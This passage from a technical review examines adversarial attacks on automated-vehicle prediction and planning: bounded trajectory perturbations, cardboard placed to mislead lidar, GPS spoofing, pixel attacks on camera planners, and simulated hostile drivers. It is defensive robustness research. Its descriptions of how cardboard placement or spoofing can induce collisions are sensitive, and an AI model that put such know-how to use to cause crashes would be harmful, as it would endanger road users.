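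Prosecutors would usually have to prove intent as well. Someone who brakes hard once can claim to have seen an animal. That excuse would be less convincing if the driver's car contained a copy of the victim's prediction model and software for computing harmful trajectories. But automated vehicles record their surroundings, so a driver who repeatedly brakes hard in front of them leaves an obvious pattern. Subtle driving would be somewhat harder to detect, but it doesn't have to stay within a metre of the unperturbed trajectory to be subtle.

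### Blocking, brake-checking and staged collisions

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area to clear debris. A driverless Waymo tried to pass them. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers used their patrol cars to block it, and it then stayed back with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one patrol car swerving into the gap the Waymo was aiming for, and reports that the officers improvised and had no contact with the company.

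The officers stopped an automated vehicle without a prediction model or a computed trajectory, which shows how little a driver needs to know to do so. Swerving across a full lane moves a car about 3.7 m from where it would have been, so a test with a 1 m bound would not include that maneuver. The officers were lawfully controlling traffic, so the incident isn't evidence of how often people are hostile to automated vehicles.

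The bound also excludes nearly all brake-checking, in which a driver brakes suddenly to alarm the driver behind. It allows a very mild version, in which the driver brakes at 1 m/s² for one second and then accelerates at the same rate for another, leaving the car exactly 1 m behind its nominal position. A vehicle following at a normal distance would hardly have to respond, although the brake lights might affect a system that recognises them.

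To box in the ego vehicle, several cars surround it and slow down together. If they slow steadily from 25 to 15 m/s over ten seconds, each ends up 50 m behind its nominal position. A bounded test can include this only if the recording already does. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck for 50 minutes behind a cluster of Waymo's own cars, a scene that a test could replay without any perturbation.

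In a typical staged collision, a fraudster brakes suddenly so that the driver behind runs into the car and seems to be at fault. The bound excludes this for the same reason it excludes brake-checking. The attacker also could not easily make contact from the next lane. Two cars 1.7 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, are 2 m apart, so a sideways shift of 1 m leaves 1 m between them. From these positions, an attacker who stays within the bound has to make the ego vehicle cause the crash, for example by making it brake so hard that a third car hits it from behind.

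### Assuming a strong attacker

Proponents of bounded attacks can reply that security researchers assume a strong attacker so that a defence doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Goodfellow points out that in a white-box setting the defender moves first and must withstand attacks designed afterwards, which is much harder than training a model against attacks that already exist. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone could obtain the prediction model or follow a path to the centimetre.

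This is a good reason to give the attacker full knowledge and perfect control of the car, but not to impose the bound, which makes the attacker weaker. An attacker who could place a car anywhere would have no motive to stay within a metre of a path that nobody can check.

A defence against a bounded attacker may also be useless against an attacker who ignores the bound. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The defence was a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues ignored this limit and altered only the background, which left the digits easy to read, and the model failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at random also made the model fail, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge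 of the model.

Jiao and colleagues trained their defence on three kinds of attack, all of which shift the observed trajectory by up to 1 m. One pushes the prediction to the right, one pushes it forward, and one maximises its average error. Training on these attacks may not prepare a model for a car that cuts in or brakes hard.

Since many defences make predictions worse in normal traffic, their value also depends on how common attacks are. Goodfellow suggests choosing between models according to how often they will be attacked. In his example with photographs, one defence was worth using only if at least 7.1% of the images were adversarial, and another was never the best choice. The defence of Jiao and colleagues reduced error by 1.66 m under attack but increased it by 0.32 m in normal traffic. If every metre of error does equal harm, this defence reduces harm overall only when more than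 16% of the observed trajectories are adversarial. If errors under attack do ten times as much harm, the threshold is still about 2%.

These thresholds may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training against attacks. Jiao and colleagues attribute a slight loss mainly to how their network compresses its input, so a different design might avoid it. Defences that don't reduce accuracy, like the smoothing that helped ADAPT on roundabouts, would be worth using even if nobody attacked automated vehicles.

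## Bounded errors in the trajectory that the vehicle perceives

The per-step bound can also apply when the other car drives normally or is parked, but the ego vehicle's record of its positions is wrong by up to ε. Cardboard beside a parked car, a false GPS signal or an ordinary detector mistake can cause such errors. Unlike in the cases discussed so far, nobody has to drive a computed path, which removes one of the main practical objections to the bound.

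### Moved and misperceived vehicles

Let pₜ be the other car's true position at time step t, and p̂ₜ the position that the ego vehicle's tracking software assigns to it. The bound becomes

‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε at every time step t.

The formula has the same form as before, but it now limits the tracker's error, not how the car drives. A car that cuts in or brakes hard can be many metres from its expected position, and the tracker may still locate it to within 30 cm. The objection that the bound excludes ordinary manoeuvres therefore doesn't apply to perception errors.

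The recorded future also remains a fair test of the prediction, though it may not be one if the other car really drives differently. If the ego vehicle only misperceives the car's approach to a turn, the car still turns as recorded, so a prediction that it will drive straight is wrong.

Measurement errors don't have to obey vehicle dynamics either. In one frame, a detector can place a parked car a metre to the side of its true position, even though the car can't slide sideways. A constant-velocity model that receives two positions per second will then predict that the car moves another 6 m into the road over the next three seconds. The perturbations can therefore include jumps that would take tens of g if a car made them.

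Tracking software reduces these jumps. A typical filter predicts the car's current position and then takes a point between that prediction and the new detection. If it always takes the midpoint and its velocity estimate is correct, errors that alternate between 1 m left and 1 m right shrink to about 33 cm each way. At ten positions per second, the remaining error still looks like sideways motion at almost 7 m/s. A constant error of 1 m passes through the filter unchanged.

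Many trackers also discard a detection that is too far from the expected position. This resembles a limit on the change per step, so it blocks sudden jumps but may let a slow drift grow well beyond a metre.

Zhang and colleagues derived their 1 m bound from lane width, which is unrelated to how large a tracker's errors can be. For misperceived vehicles, ε has to be based on the accuracy of the sensors and software, or on what an attacker can do to them.

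### Cardboard beside a parked car

Lou and colleagues attack the ego vehicle's lidar perception instead of driving a car themselves. Objects near a parked car add points to the lidar scan, causing the detector to draw the car's box in a slightly wrong place or at a wrong angle. The tracker passes this error to the prediction model, which may predict that the car is pulling out.

To build the attack, Lou and colleagues first measure the distribution of errors that such objects can cause, and use it to search for an error that misleads the prediction model whatever the ego vehicle's speed. They then look for object placements that produce this error. They target only the most recent position because they found that prediction models are vulnerable to an error in a single position. On a public driving dataset, the attack caused collisions in up to 63% of cases.

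Yu and colleagues extended the attack to several frames, because an error in one frame is easy to filter out and has no effect on earlier predictions. They placed objects at random 1,000 times, recorded the resulting errors in position and heading, and fitted a normal distribution to each. For each of five consecutive predictions, they computed the error in the latest position that would bring the parked car's predicted path closest to the ego vehicle's planned path. They then searched for positions for three small pieces of cardboard that would reproduce all five errors as the ego vehicle approached.

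They tested this on 50 scenes that they picked by hand from nuScenes, adding the cardboard to the lidar data by simulation.

| Objects near the parked car | Distance between predicted and planned paths | Change in the ego vehicle's plan | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Best of several random placements | 8.20 m | 1.00 m | 27% |
| Placed by Lou and colleagues' method | 7.21 m | 1.19 m | 42% |
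| Placed by Yu and colleagues' method | 6.44 m | 2.39 m | 64% |

Over four consecutive time steps, the collision rate averaged 53% for the new method and 26% for the older one. On AgentFormer, a prediction model the attacker didn't know, the rates were 26% and 28%, so the new method's advantage disappeared.

The older method also depends heavily on where the ego vehicle is. When the vehicle was 10 cm from the planned spot, the average distance between the two paths rose from 7.2 m to 10.3 m, more than without any attack. The attack still changed the prediction, but on average moved it away from the ego vehicle. With the new method, the distance stayed below 7.5 m even when the ego vehicle was 1 m from the planned spot.

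The collision rates call for some caution. Yu and colleagues count a collision when the outlines of the two vehicles overlap at any of the next six time steps, but the definition doesn't specify whether the parked car's position is its real one or the one the model predicts. If it is the predicted one, the 64% would be a rate of predicted collisions. The sample is also small, so some of the differences between test conditions are probably due to chance. Turning the cardboard to different angles gave rates between 46% and 72%, and a search with 15 candidate placements at a time gave a lower rate (44%) than one with 10 (64%).

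### Whether the errors fit the bound

An L-infinity bound with a fixed ε sets the same error limit at every time step and lets the adversary choose each error separately. The cardboard attacks only partly match these assumptions.

Yu and colleagues cut off each error at three standard deviations of the errors that the random object placements produced, separately for the two position coordinates and the heading, instead of using a fixed ε. The limit therefore depends on how the detector reacts to the objects. It is 1 m along a coordinate only if the standard deviation is about 33 cm. This is a better way to set a limit than lane width because it is based on errors that objects on the road can cause.

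Yu and colleagues describe the errors in different frames as uncorrelated, and their first search chooses them one at a time. An attacker on a road can't do this, because the same three pieces of cardboard stay in place while the ego vehicle drives past, so one arrangement has to produce all five errors. The second search looks for the arrangement that comes closest to the target errors, but the closest match may still be some way from them. A test that lets the adversary pick any error at each step therefore allows more freedom than an attacker using cardboard has.

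### Spoofing the ego vehicle's own position

An attacker can also disturb the perception of every nearby object at once by corrupting the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. A spinning lidar records the points in a scan at slightly different moments while the vehicle is moving. At 30 m/s, with 20 rotations per second, the vehicle travels 1.5 m during one rotation. The software uses the motion estimate to correct for this, so an error in the estimate distorts the whole scan.

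*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) proposes causing such errors with false GPS signals. According to the paper, the vehicle should notice spoofing on the scale of metres, because it also estimates its position from inertial sensors, cameras and lidar. The paper therefore limits the shifts to 10 cm and the rotations to 0.01, and tests the attack on PointRCNN, a lidar detector, using 1,000 scans from nuScenes. The table gives the detector's average precision for the cars that are easiest to detect, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones.

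| Error in the ego vehicle's estimated motion | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Random shifts with a standard deviation of 10 cm | 17.0 |
| Shifts chosen by the attacker | 11.7 |
| Shifts chosen by the attacker that vary smoothly | 12.5 |
| Shifts and rotations chosen by the attacker | 0.2 |

An error of 10 cm in one quantity changes size in the next. In four scans that the paper shows, an attack made a second detector lose 7, 20, 8 and 6 objects. A car that the detector misses has no perceived position, so no value of ε describes the error. No value of ε describes the error either when the detector reports a car that isn't there.

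Random shifts did most of the damage that chosen shifts did, which suggests the detector is sensitive to any distortion of this size. The comparison slightly favours the random shifts because about a third of them exceed 10 cm.

The simulation probably makes the attack look easier than it would be on a road. nuScenes has annotations only every half second, so the simulation uses a lidar rotation time of half a second instead of a twentieth of a second. For the position error to change by 10 cm during a rotation, the vehicle's estimate of its own speed then has to be wrong by 0.2 m/s. With a real rotation time, it would have to be wrong by 2 m/s, which other sensors could detect much more easily.

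### Ordinary tracking errors

Without an attacker, the natural choice for ε would be the largest error a good tracker makes. Detection benchmarks don't supply this number directly. The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the true centre, and averages the scores over these four distances. These distances are scoring tolerances and don't measure the typical error. The benchmark also reports a mean position error, but only for detections within 2 m of a real object, which excludes the largest errors.

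The results for PointRCNN at least show that errors depend on distance. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, meaning the shared volume divided by the combined volume. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a box of the right size and heading passes if it is off by no more than about 0.8 m lengthwise or 0.3 m sideways. Without an attack, the detector's average precision was 47.4 for cars up to 30 m away, 2.2 between 30 and 50 m, and 0.2 beyond that. Some of the failures are missed cars or boxes of the wrong size, and newer detectors do much better. Still, a single ε for all distances looks hard to defend.

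A hard limit is also a poor model of random errors. If a tracker's errors along each axis follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 cm, independently at each step, about one position in 260 would be off by more than 1 m. At ten positions per second, roughly 7% of two-second histories would contain at least one such error.

The other 93% would satisfy the bound but not resemble an attack. If a harmful pattern needs each of 20 positions to be off to a particular side, random errors produce it about once in a million histories, even if errors of any size count. Failing a bounded test is therefore little evidence of how a model handles random noise of that size, although passing is strong evidence that the model can cope with it, provided the search for the worst case was thorough.

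Real tracking errors are often not independent, which makes some harmful patterns more likely. A lidar behind a car measures mainly its rear, so the detector has to estimate the car's length. If the estimate is 1 m too short, the centre of the box is half a metre too close. When the ego vehicle starts to overtake and the side of the car comes into view, the box grows and its centre moves forward. If this takes a second, the tracker may add half a metre per second to its estimate of the car's speed. An error like this persists over many steps, so a filter that removes zigzags will let most of it through.

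GPS alone can be off by much more than a metre. *Fooling LiDAR Perception* cites errors of more than 2 to 10 m from disturbances in the upper atmosphere, and of up to 50 m horizontally during a solar radio burst. A vehicle that combines several sensors can filter out most of this error.

### Bounds on what a reinforcement-learning driver observes

Some recent studies apply an L-infinity bound to everything a driving system observes at one moment, rather than to a track of past positions. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a reward. Each program controls only the acceleration of a car turning left across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. It observes the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles.

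The adversary is a second program that learns when a wrong acceleration would lead to a crash. At each step, it chooses the acceleration it wants, then searches for the change δ to the observation that brings the driver closest to it, subject to

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The notation means that no number in the observation may change by more than ε. The researchers also trained a driver against this adversary, which they call IGCARL.

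Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that constant interference is unrealistic because danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments. Their adversary can alter the observation in at most 5 of up to 30 steps and must choose which ones. They trained a driving agent called CARRL to resist it. The table gives collision rates from both studies, with PPO, a standard training method, for comparison.

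| Driver | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, attacked throughout | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% | – |
| IGCARL, attacked throughout | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% | – |
| PPO, at most 5 attacked steps | 0% | – | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| CARRL, at most 5 attacked steps | 0% | – | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

Five well-timed errors were nearly as harmful to the standard driver as constant ones. CARRL resisted them well up to 0.05, partly by driving more slowly (11 m/s on average, compared with 13 m/s for PPO). But its collision rate rose ninefold between 0.05 and 0.07, so testing only up to 0.05 would have made it seem nearly immune.

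IGCARL crashed less often with an error bound of 0.05 than with 0.03. A single driver's worst-case crash rate can't fall as the bound grows, because the larger bound permits every error that the smaller one does. Either the adversary missed errors at 0.05 that would have caused more crashes, or the researchers trained a separate driver for each bound.

### One ε for metres, speeds and angles

Both studies list ε without a unit, and the observation mixes distances, speeds and angles, so it is hard to judge whether 0.05 is a large error. Researchers often scale such inputs before training, for example by dividing each one by its largest value. The table shows what 0.05 would mean with and without scaling, using the 200 m observation range of Wei and colleagues, the speed limit of 15 m/s in both studies, and a maximum angle of 180°.

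| Observed quantity | ε = 0.05 in metres, seconds and radians | ε = 0.05 after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 cm | 10 m |
| Speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Direction | 2.9° | 9° |

In the middle column, the distance error is smaller than a good lidar detector's, but a direction error of 2.9° shifts the perceived position of a car 50 m away by 2.5 m sideways, compared with only 0.5 m for a car 10 m away. In the right-hand column, the driver may believe that an oncoming car is 10 m farther away than it is, so a crash would not be surprising.

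The bound also allows a car's observed positions and velocities to be inconsistent. Over several steps, its observed distance can shrink while its observed velocity points away from the ego vehicle. A tracker that estimates position and velocity together would rarely produce this combination, so the bound permits errors that rarely occur in real perception. A separate limit for each quantity, based on measured errors, would solve the problem of units but still allow these inconsistencies.

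### Imitation-learned drivers

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states its units more clearly, and its result shows how misleading a single ε can be. The team trained three models to imitate human driving at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, and ran them live on an Audi Q8 without letting them control the car. Each model receives 97 numbers and outputs a planned 20-step trajectory for the ego vehicle.

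Four of the numbers describe the ego vehicle's motion, three describe its position relative to the lane, 80 describe the ten nearest objects, and ten indicate whether each object slot is in use. The attack may change each number by up to 0.05, and Mohan and colleagues state that they did not scale the inputs first.

An error of 0.05 in an object's position is presumably 5 cm, which is tiny. In the lane's curvature, it is 0.05 per metre if the unit is the usual one, so a straight road can look like a bend with a radius of 20 m. The number that marks a slot as used is either 0 or 1, and the attack can change a 1 to 0.95, which no working perception system would output.

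Without an attack, the average displacement error (ADE) was below 0.08 m for all three models. A one-step gradient attack raised the final displacement error (FDE) to between 1.9 and 3.0 m, and a ten-step attack raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 m. No model was consistently the most robust. Under the ten-step attack, the simplest network had an FDE of 5.3 m at one junction and 8.0 m at another, while the transformer, a larger and more flexible network, had FDEs of 6.8 m and 5.4 m at the same junctions.

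The false curvature alone could account for errors of this size. A car that follows a bend with a 20 m radius for two seconds at 8 m/s ends up about 6 m from where it would be on a straight road. The model's plan may therefore be a sensible response to badly wrong information about the road. Mohan and colleagues leave attacks on separate groups of inputs to future work, so the experiment can't show whether errors in the positions of other cars would do harm.

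This threat model assumes that the attacker has bypassed or compromised the perception system. An attacker with that much access could write any numbers into the 97 slots and would have no reason to keep the changes within 0.05.

### Why a small pixel error can move the path by metres

Systems that plan directly from camera images may have no list of positions to perturb, so researchers bound the change to each pixel instead. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) presents an attack called DERAIL and tests it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes. DERAIL can change each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

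| Planner | Collision rate without attack | Collision rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% |

All four planners turn the images into an internal map of the scene, use it to score candidate trajectories, and output the one with the highest score. Bouzidi and colleagues point out two ways small errors become large. First, the change to each pixel may be tiny, but an image has many pixels, and the attack chooses the changes so that their effects on the internal map add up. Second, some planners then refine their candidates in several rounds, and each round can enlarge the error from the one before.

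Because the planner picks only the highest-scoring candidate, a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the path. Suppose a safe candidate scores 0.52 and one that ends 3 m to its left scores 0.50. Lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.009 each leaves the planned path unchanged, but changing each by 0.011 moves the end of the path 3 m to the left. The size of the jump depends on how far apart the candidates are, not on ε. Bouzidi and colleagues report deviations of 2 to 5 m under their pixel bound.

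They express the condition for such a switch as

2 · L · ‖ΔZ‖ > m.

Here ΔZ is the change in the internal map, L is the most that a score can change per unit of ΔZ, and m is the gap between the two scores. The paper calls the condition sufficient for a switch, but its derivation only shows that the condition is necessary. L is an upper limit, so a change that satisfies the condition may still barely affect the scores. The collision rates are better evidence of the danger than the formula.

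The experiments also show that the pixel bound alone doesn't determine the result. Under the same bound, an attack designed only to distort DiffusionDrive's internal map left the model's collision rate at 1.0%. When DERAIL was used against GTRS-Aug, reducing the bound from 8 to 2 lowered the collision rate from 51% to 30% in a smaller sample, and raising the bound from 16 to 32 had no effect.

DERAIL in this form requires access to the camera feed. To model an attacker without that access, Bouzidi and colleagues simulated a printed patch that covers half of another vehicle in the image. The patch could take any colours, so the pixel bound doesn't apply to it, but they used the same patch in all scenes. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Dense's from 0.7% to 2.9%.

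## Other ways to limit an adversarial driver

A per-step bound suits researchers who, like Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, want the adversarial vehicle to keep its original manoeuvre. Researchers who want to test how a planner handles a cut-in or a sudden stop need a different limit. They have tried restricting what the vehicle can physically do, how unusual its driving may be, where it may be heading, and how many vehicles may attack. All of these restrictions allow new manoeuvres, but they also allow some collisions that no driver could have prevented.

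### Physical limits alone

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changes a vehicle's acceleration and the rate at which its path's curvature changes by limited amounts at each time step, and can also shift its starting position, heading and speed within set limits. A bicycle model then computes the vehicle's positions. Unlike the later attack by Cao and colleagues, AdvSim does not penalize straying more than 1 m from the recording, so small changes add up. For example, an extra 2 m/s² for five seconds puts a car 25 m ahead of where it would have been.

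AdvSim also forbids the adversarial vehicle from colliding with other road users or with the ego vehicle's recorded, human-driven trajectory. To enforce this, it draws many random trajectories, discards those that break the rule, and replaces each candidate with the nearest one that remains. The rule guarantees that the ego vehicle has at least one safe path, the one the human drove. It also excludes some of the most plausible attacks, including most brake-checking. If the human followed another car at a steady speed, that car can't brake hard in the test, because the ego vehicle would run into it on the recorded trajectory.

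The search treats the driving system as a black box. For each candidate trajectory, AdvSim removes the real car from the lidar scans, adds it back at its new positions and runs the whole system, from detection to planning. Wang and colleagues compared several search methods on a planner called P3. Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to choose the next trajectory, caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes after 75 trials per scene. A genetic algorithm caused them in only 23.3% after 1,600 trials per scene.

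The table shows the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds. NMP and P3 are neural planners trained as a whole, PLT has separate modules, and the imitation learner copies human paths directly.

| Driving system | Recorded traffic | One adversarial vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The collision rates in recorded traffic are high partly because the test is open-loop. The vehicle makes one five-second plan from one second of lidar data and doesn't update it. Wang and colleagues also picked the parts of each recording with the most potential conflicts. A vehicle that replanned would probably avoid many of these collisions, with or without an adversary.

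The attack on P3 was weaker with five adversarial vehicles than with one. The collision rate was 32.0% with one vehicle, 33.5% with two and 26.9% with five. Five vehicles can do everything one can, so the search must have missed stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect they sampled too few trajectories per vehicle.

Training P3 on adversarial scenes cut its collision rate in such scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%, and in recorded traffic from 8.5% to 7.3%. But training on difficult real recordings alone achieved most of this gain, lowering the rates to 21.1% and 7.0%.

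### Closeness to a learned model of traffic

A car can obey every physical limit and still drive in a way no person would, for example by swerving across a verge for no reason. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) tried to exclude such driving with a model trained on real traffic from nuScenes. Their method, STRIVE, represents each vehicle's possible future as a short list of numbers, z. Given the vehicle's past and the map, the model assigns each z a probability and converts it into accelerations, which a bicycle model turns into positions. Even an improbable z therefore produces motion that obeys the bicycle model.

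The search adjusts z for all the vehicles around the ego vehicle until one of them hits it. To keep the traffic realistic, it adds a penalty for each vehicle:

−γ · log p(z)

An improbable future costs more, but the weight γ differs between vehicles. If we look at a single moment, with dᵢ the distance in metres between vehicle i and the ego vehicle, it is

γᵢ = 1 − exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ).

Suppose one car is 2 m away and another is 5 m away. Their weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the model of normal traffic hardly constrains the nearer car, which is the attacker, but almost fully constrains the bystander.

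Rempe and colleagues did this because the training data contain no collisions, and with a large penalty the vehicles had trouble hitting anything. As a result, the limit is weakest for the adversarial vehicle. That vehicle still has to obey the bicycle model, and further penalties discourage it from leaving the road or hitting bystanders.

The researchers tested a rule-based planner that replans five times a second but can't change lanes. It collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% after the search. For each collision, a further search looked for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe while the attacker drove as before. It found one in 86.8% of cases, and the researchers discarded the rest. This check can count a collision as avoidable when a driver couldn't have avoided it, because the search uses the attacker's whole future path, while a driver has to react as things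 happen.

The attacks included turning in front of the planner and pulling into oncoming traffic. Head-on collisions were the most common type, partly because the planner could not swerve out of its lane. This is a real design flaw, but the number of head-on attacks reflects that flaw and does not measure how often people drive into oncoming traffic.

Retuning the planner on both normal and adversarial scenes cut its collision rate on a separate set of attacks from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised its rate in normal traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. A second group of settings, which the planner used only when it classified the situation as dangerous, cut the rate under attack to 54.3% and left the rate in normal traffic at 4.6%.

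Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with an AdvSim-style attack, which changes one car's acceleration and steering without a learned model. The ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, and the comparison includes only scenes where both attacks caused a collision.

| | AdvSim-style attack | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
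| Search found a safe path for the ego vehicle | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The attack in the middle column keeps AdvSim's physical limits but drops its rule against hitting the recorded path, because in this test hitting that path was the only way to cause a collision. In about a quarter of the collisions, the search found no way to avoid the crash.

### A hostile destination

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions*, separate the attacker's hostile choice of destination from the way the car drives there. Their method, IntSim, defines a driver's intention as the car's position at the end of the planning period. It changes that position, then uses a model trained on ordinary traffic to generate the trajectory.

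To find a hostile destination, IntSim computes a whole trajectory for one vehicle. At some moment the vehicle must come close enough to the ego vehicle's expected position to hit it:

‖pₜ(attacker) − pₜ(ego)‖ ≤ d for at least one t.

The trajectory must also stay on the road and within limits on speed, acceleration and turning. Among the trajectories that qualify, the search looks for the one whose acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are most typical of recorded driving. IntSim then keeps only the last position of that trajectory. The learned model generates the path to that point, so the final trajectory may miss the ego vehicle after all.

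Huang and colleagues tested what each component contributes, again with an ego vehicle that replays its recorded path in nuScenes.

| Destination | Path to it | Collisions | Attacker leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Learned model | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| Search | Search | 45.6% | 16.0% |
| Search | Learned model | 40.6% | 10.4% |
| Point between the attacker and the ego vehicle's path | Learned model | 75.9% | 24.1% |

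The learned model on its own almost never causes a collision. When it is given a crude destination near the ego vehicle's path, it causes a collision in three quarters of the scenes, but its accelerations are far from those of real drivers. The off-road figures are useful only for comparison, because the measure counts 9.4% of the recorded vehicles as having left the road.

In closed-loop tests against the rule-based planner from STRIVE, IntSim caused collisions in 26.4% of scenes, compared with 24.0% for STRIVE, and needed about 1.2 seconds per step instead of 27. In another closed-loop test, on Waymo data, Huang and colleagues attacked a planner trained by reinforcement learning and compared IntSim with CAT, a 2023 method. CAT samples several futures from a prediction model and uses the one most likely to end in a collision with the ego vehicle, so it is limited to futures that the model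 generates. CAT raised the planner's collision rate from 19.0% to 36.7%, and IntSim raised it to 45.3%.

The planner was a poor driver to begin with, crashing in 19% of recorded scenes. Training it against IntSim's attacks instead of recorded traffic cut its collision rate under those attacks from 34.0% to 26.3%, but the rate at which it left the road rose by about as much, from 24.3% to 32.0%. The planner may have learned to avoid some collisions by driving off the road.

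IntSim estimates the ego vehicle's path from earlier runs, so a planner that behaves differently in the current run may avoid the collision. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many of the collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided, which makes their higher collision rates harder to interpret than STRIVE's.

### Guided diffusion

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* by Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the tester chooses the hostile manoeuvre. Their diffusion model learns to recover real trajectories from noisy versions. To generate traffic, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of 20 steps, leaving plausible trajectories. To generate an attack, the researchers also push the adversarial vehicle's trajectory toward the chosen manoeuvre during the later steps.

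The push follows the gradient of a score they call an energy. For a cut-in, it is

E = (1/n) Σₖ (distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane at step k)².

A car that stays in the next lane, 3.7 m away, has an energy of 13.7, and the energy falls toward zero as the car moves over. For braking, the energy rises when the car travels farther than it would at a target speed, which the researchers gradually lower. They can combine the two energies so that a car ahead brakes until the gap is small and then cuts in. Another energy discourages driving off the road.

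The attack has no fixed limit on distance or improbability. How unusual the driving becomes depends on how strongly the researchers steer the model away from the driving it learned. The attack also adapts to the ego vehicle, because the model generates new trajectories at every simulation step. A controller then drives the adversarial car along them using a bicycle model.

Pal and colleagues found that an attacker that only minimises the time to collision aims for the ego vehicle's current position, which often causes an abrupt crash with little chance to react. They therefore make the attacker aim for where the ego vehicle will be slightly later. With a one-second lead, the attacker aims 15 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. This gives the ego vehicle some room to brake, though the researchers don't report how many unavoidable collisions remain.

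They used a combined cut-in and braking attack on nuPlan to test an existing diffusion planner and their own variant of it, which combines scene and trajectory information earlier. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Score without attack | Score under attack | At-fault collisions without attack | At-fault collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.5 | 67.3 | 4% | 23% |
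| New variant | 84.7 | 54.0 | 4% | 26% |

The variant did better in normal traffic but lost more than twice as many points under attack. With only 25 scenes, the difference between 23% and 26% is less than one scene, so the collision rates don't show that either planner collides less often. The researchers hand-picked the scenes from 1,118, using criteria they had set beforehand, and say they can't rule out unintended bias.

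In the cut-in and braking scenes, both planners braked but never tried to steer around the attacker. At junctions, where braking alone wasn't enough, both did badly.

This approach finds failures only in manoeuvres the tester thought of. The researchers check realism by comparing the attacker's speed, acceleration and jerk with those in normal driving. A driver who brakes moderately hard for no reason would pass this check, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a hostile person who drives competently.

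### At most two attackers

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of attackers. Its method, Adversarial World Modeling (AWM), starts from a model that predicts traffic by choosing a short movement for each vehicle at each step, much as a language model chooses the next word. AWM makes one or two vehicles attackers and trains them to lower the planner's score for safety and progress. The other vehicles use the original model's behaviour as their reference.

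Because the attacker role is a setting inside the model, the researchers can switch it off for one car and rerun the scene to measure that car's contribution. Suppose the planner scores 0.9 in normal traffic, 0.8 when only car A attacks, 0.85 when only car B attacks, and 0.4 when both do. Starting from the joint attack, switching off A's role raises the score by 0.45, and switching off B's raises it by 0.4. Alone, the two cars lower the score by only 0.1 and 0.05, so most of the harm comes from their cooperation, such as boxing in the ego vehicle. A separate part of the system adds a second attacker only if it predicts that doing so would make the scene harder for the planner.

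Limiting the number of attackers doesn't restrict what each one does, so a single car may still ram the ego vehicle. The limits on its behavior come from the movements available to the model, which resemble recorded driving, and from checks for impossible motion and driving off the road.

Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in closed loop on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Each cell gives the score in learned normal traffic, followed by the score under attack. Higher is better in every column, and the last two columns are parts of the overall score.

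| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Keeping a safe time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 70.8 → 68.1 | 84.7 → 83.6 | 73.3 → 69.5 |
| IDM with lane changes | 55.6 → 53.2 | 80.5 → 80.2 | 65.4 → 62.1 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 65.5 → 64.2 | 87.7 → 89.0 | 71.0 → 69.5 |
| PLUTO | 76.6 → 73.6 | 92.5 → 92.1 | 85.4 → 82.0 |
| PlanTF | 69.6 → 66.9 | 86.2 → 87.0 | 78.7 → 74.6 |
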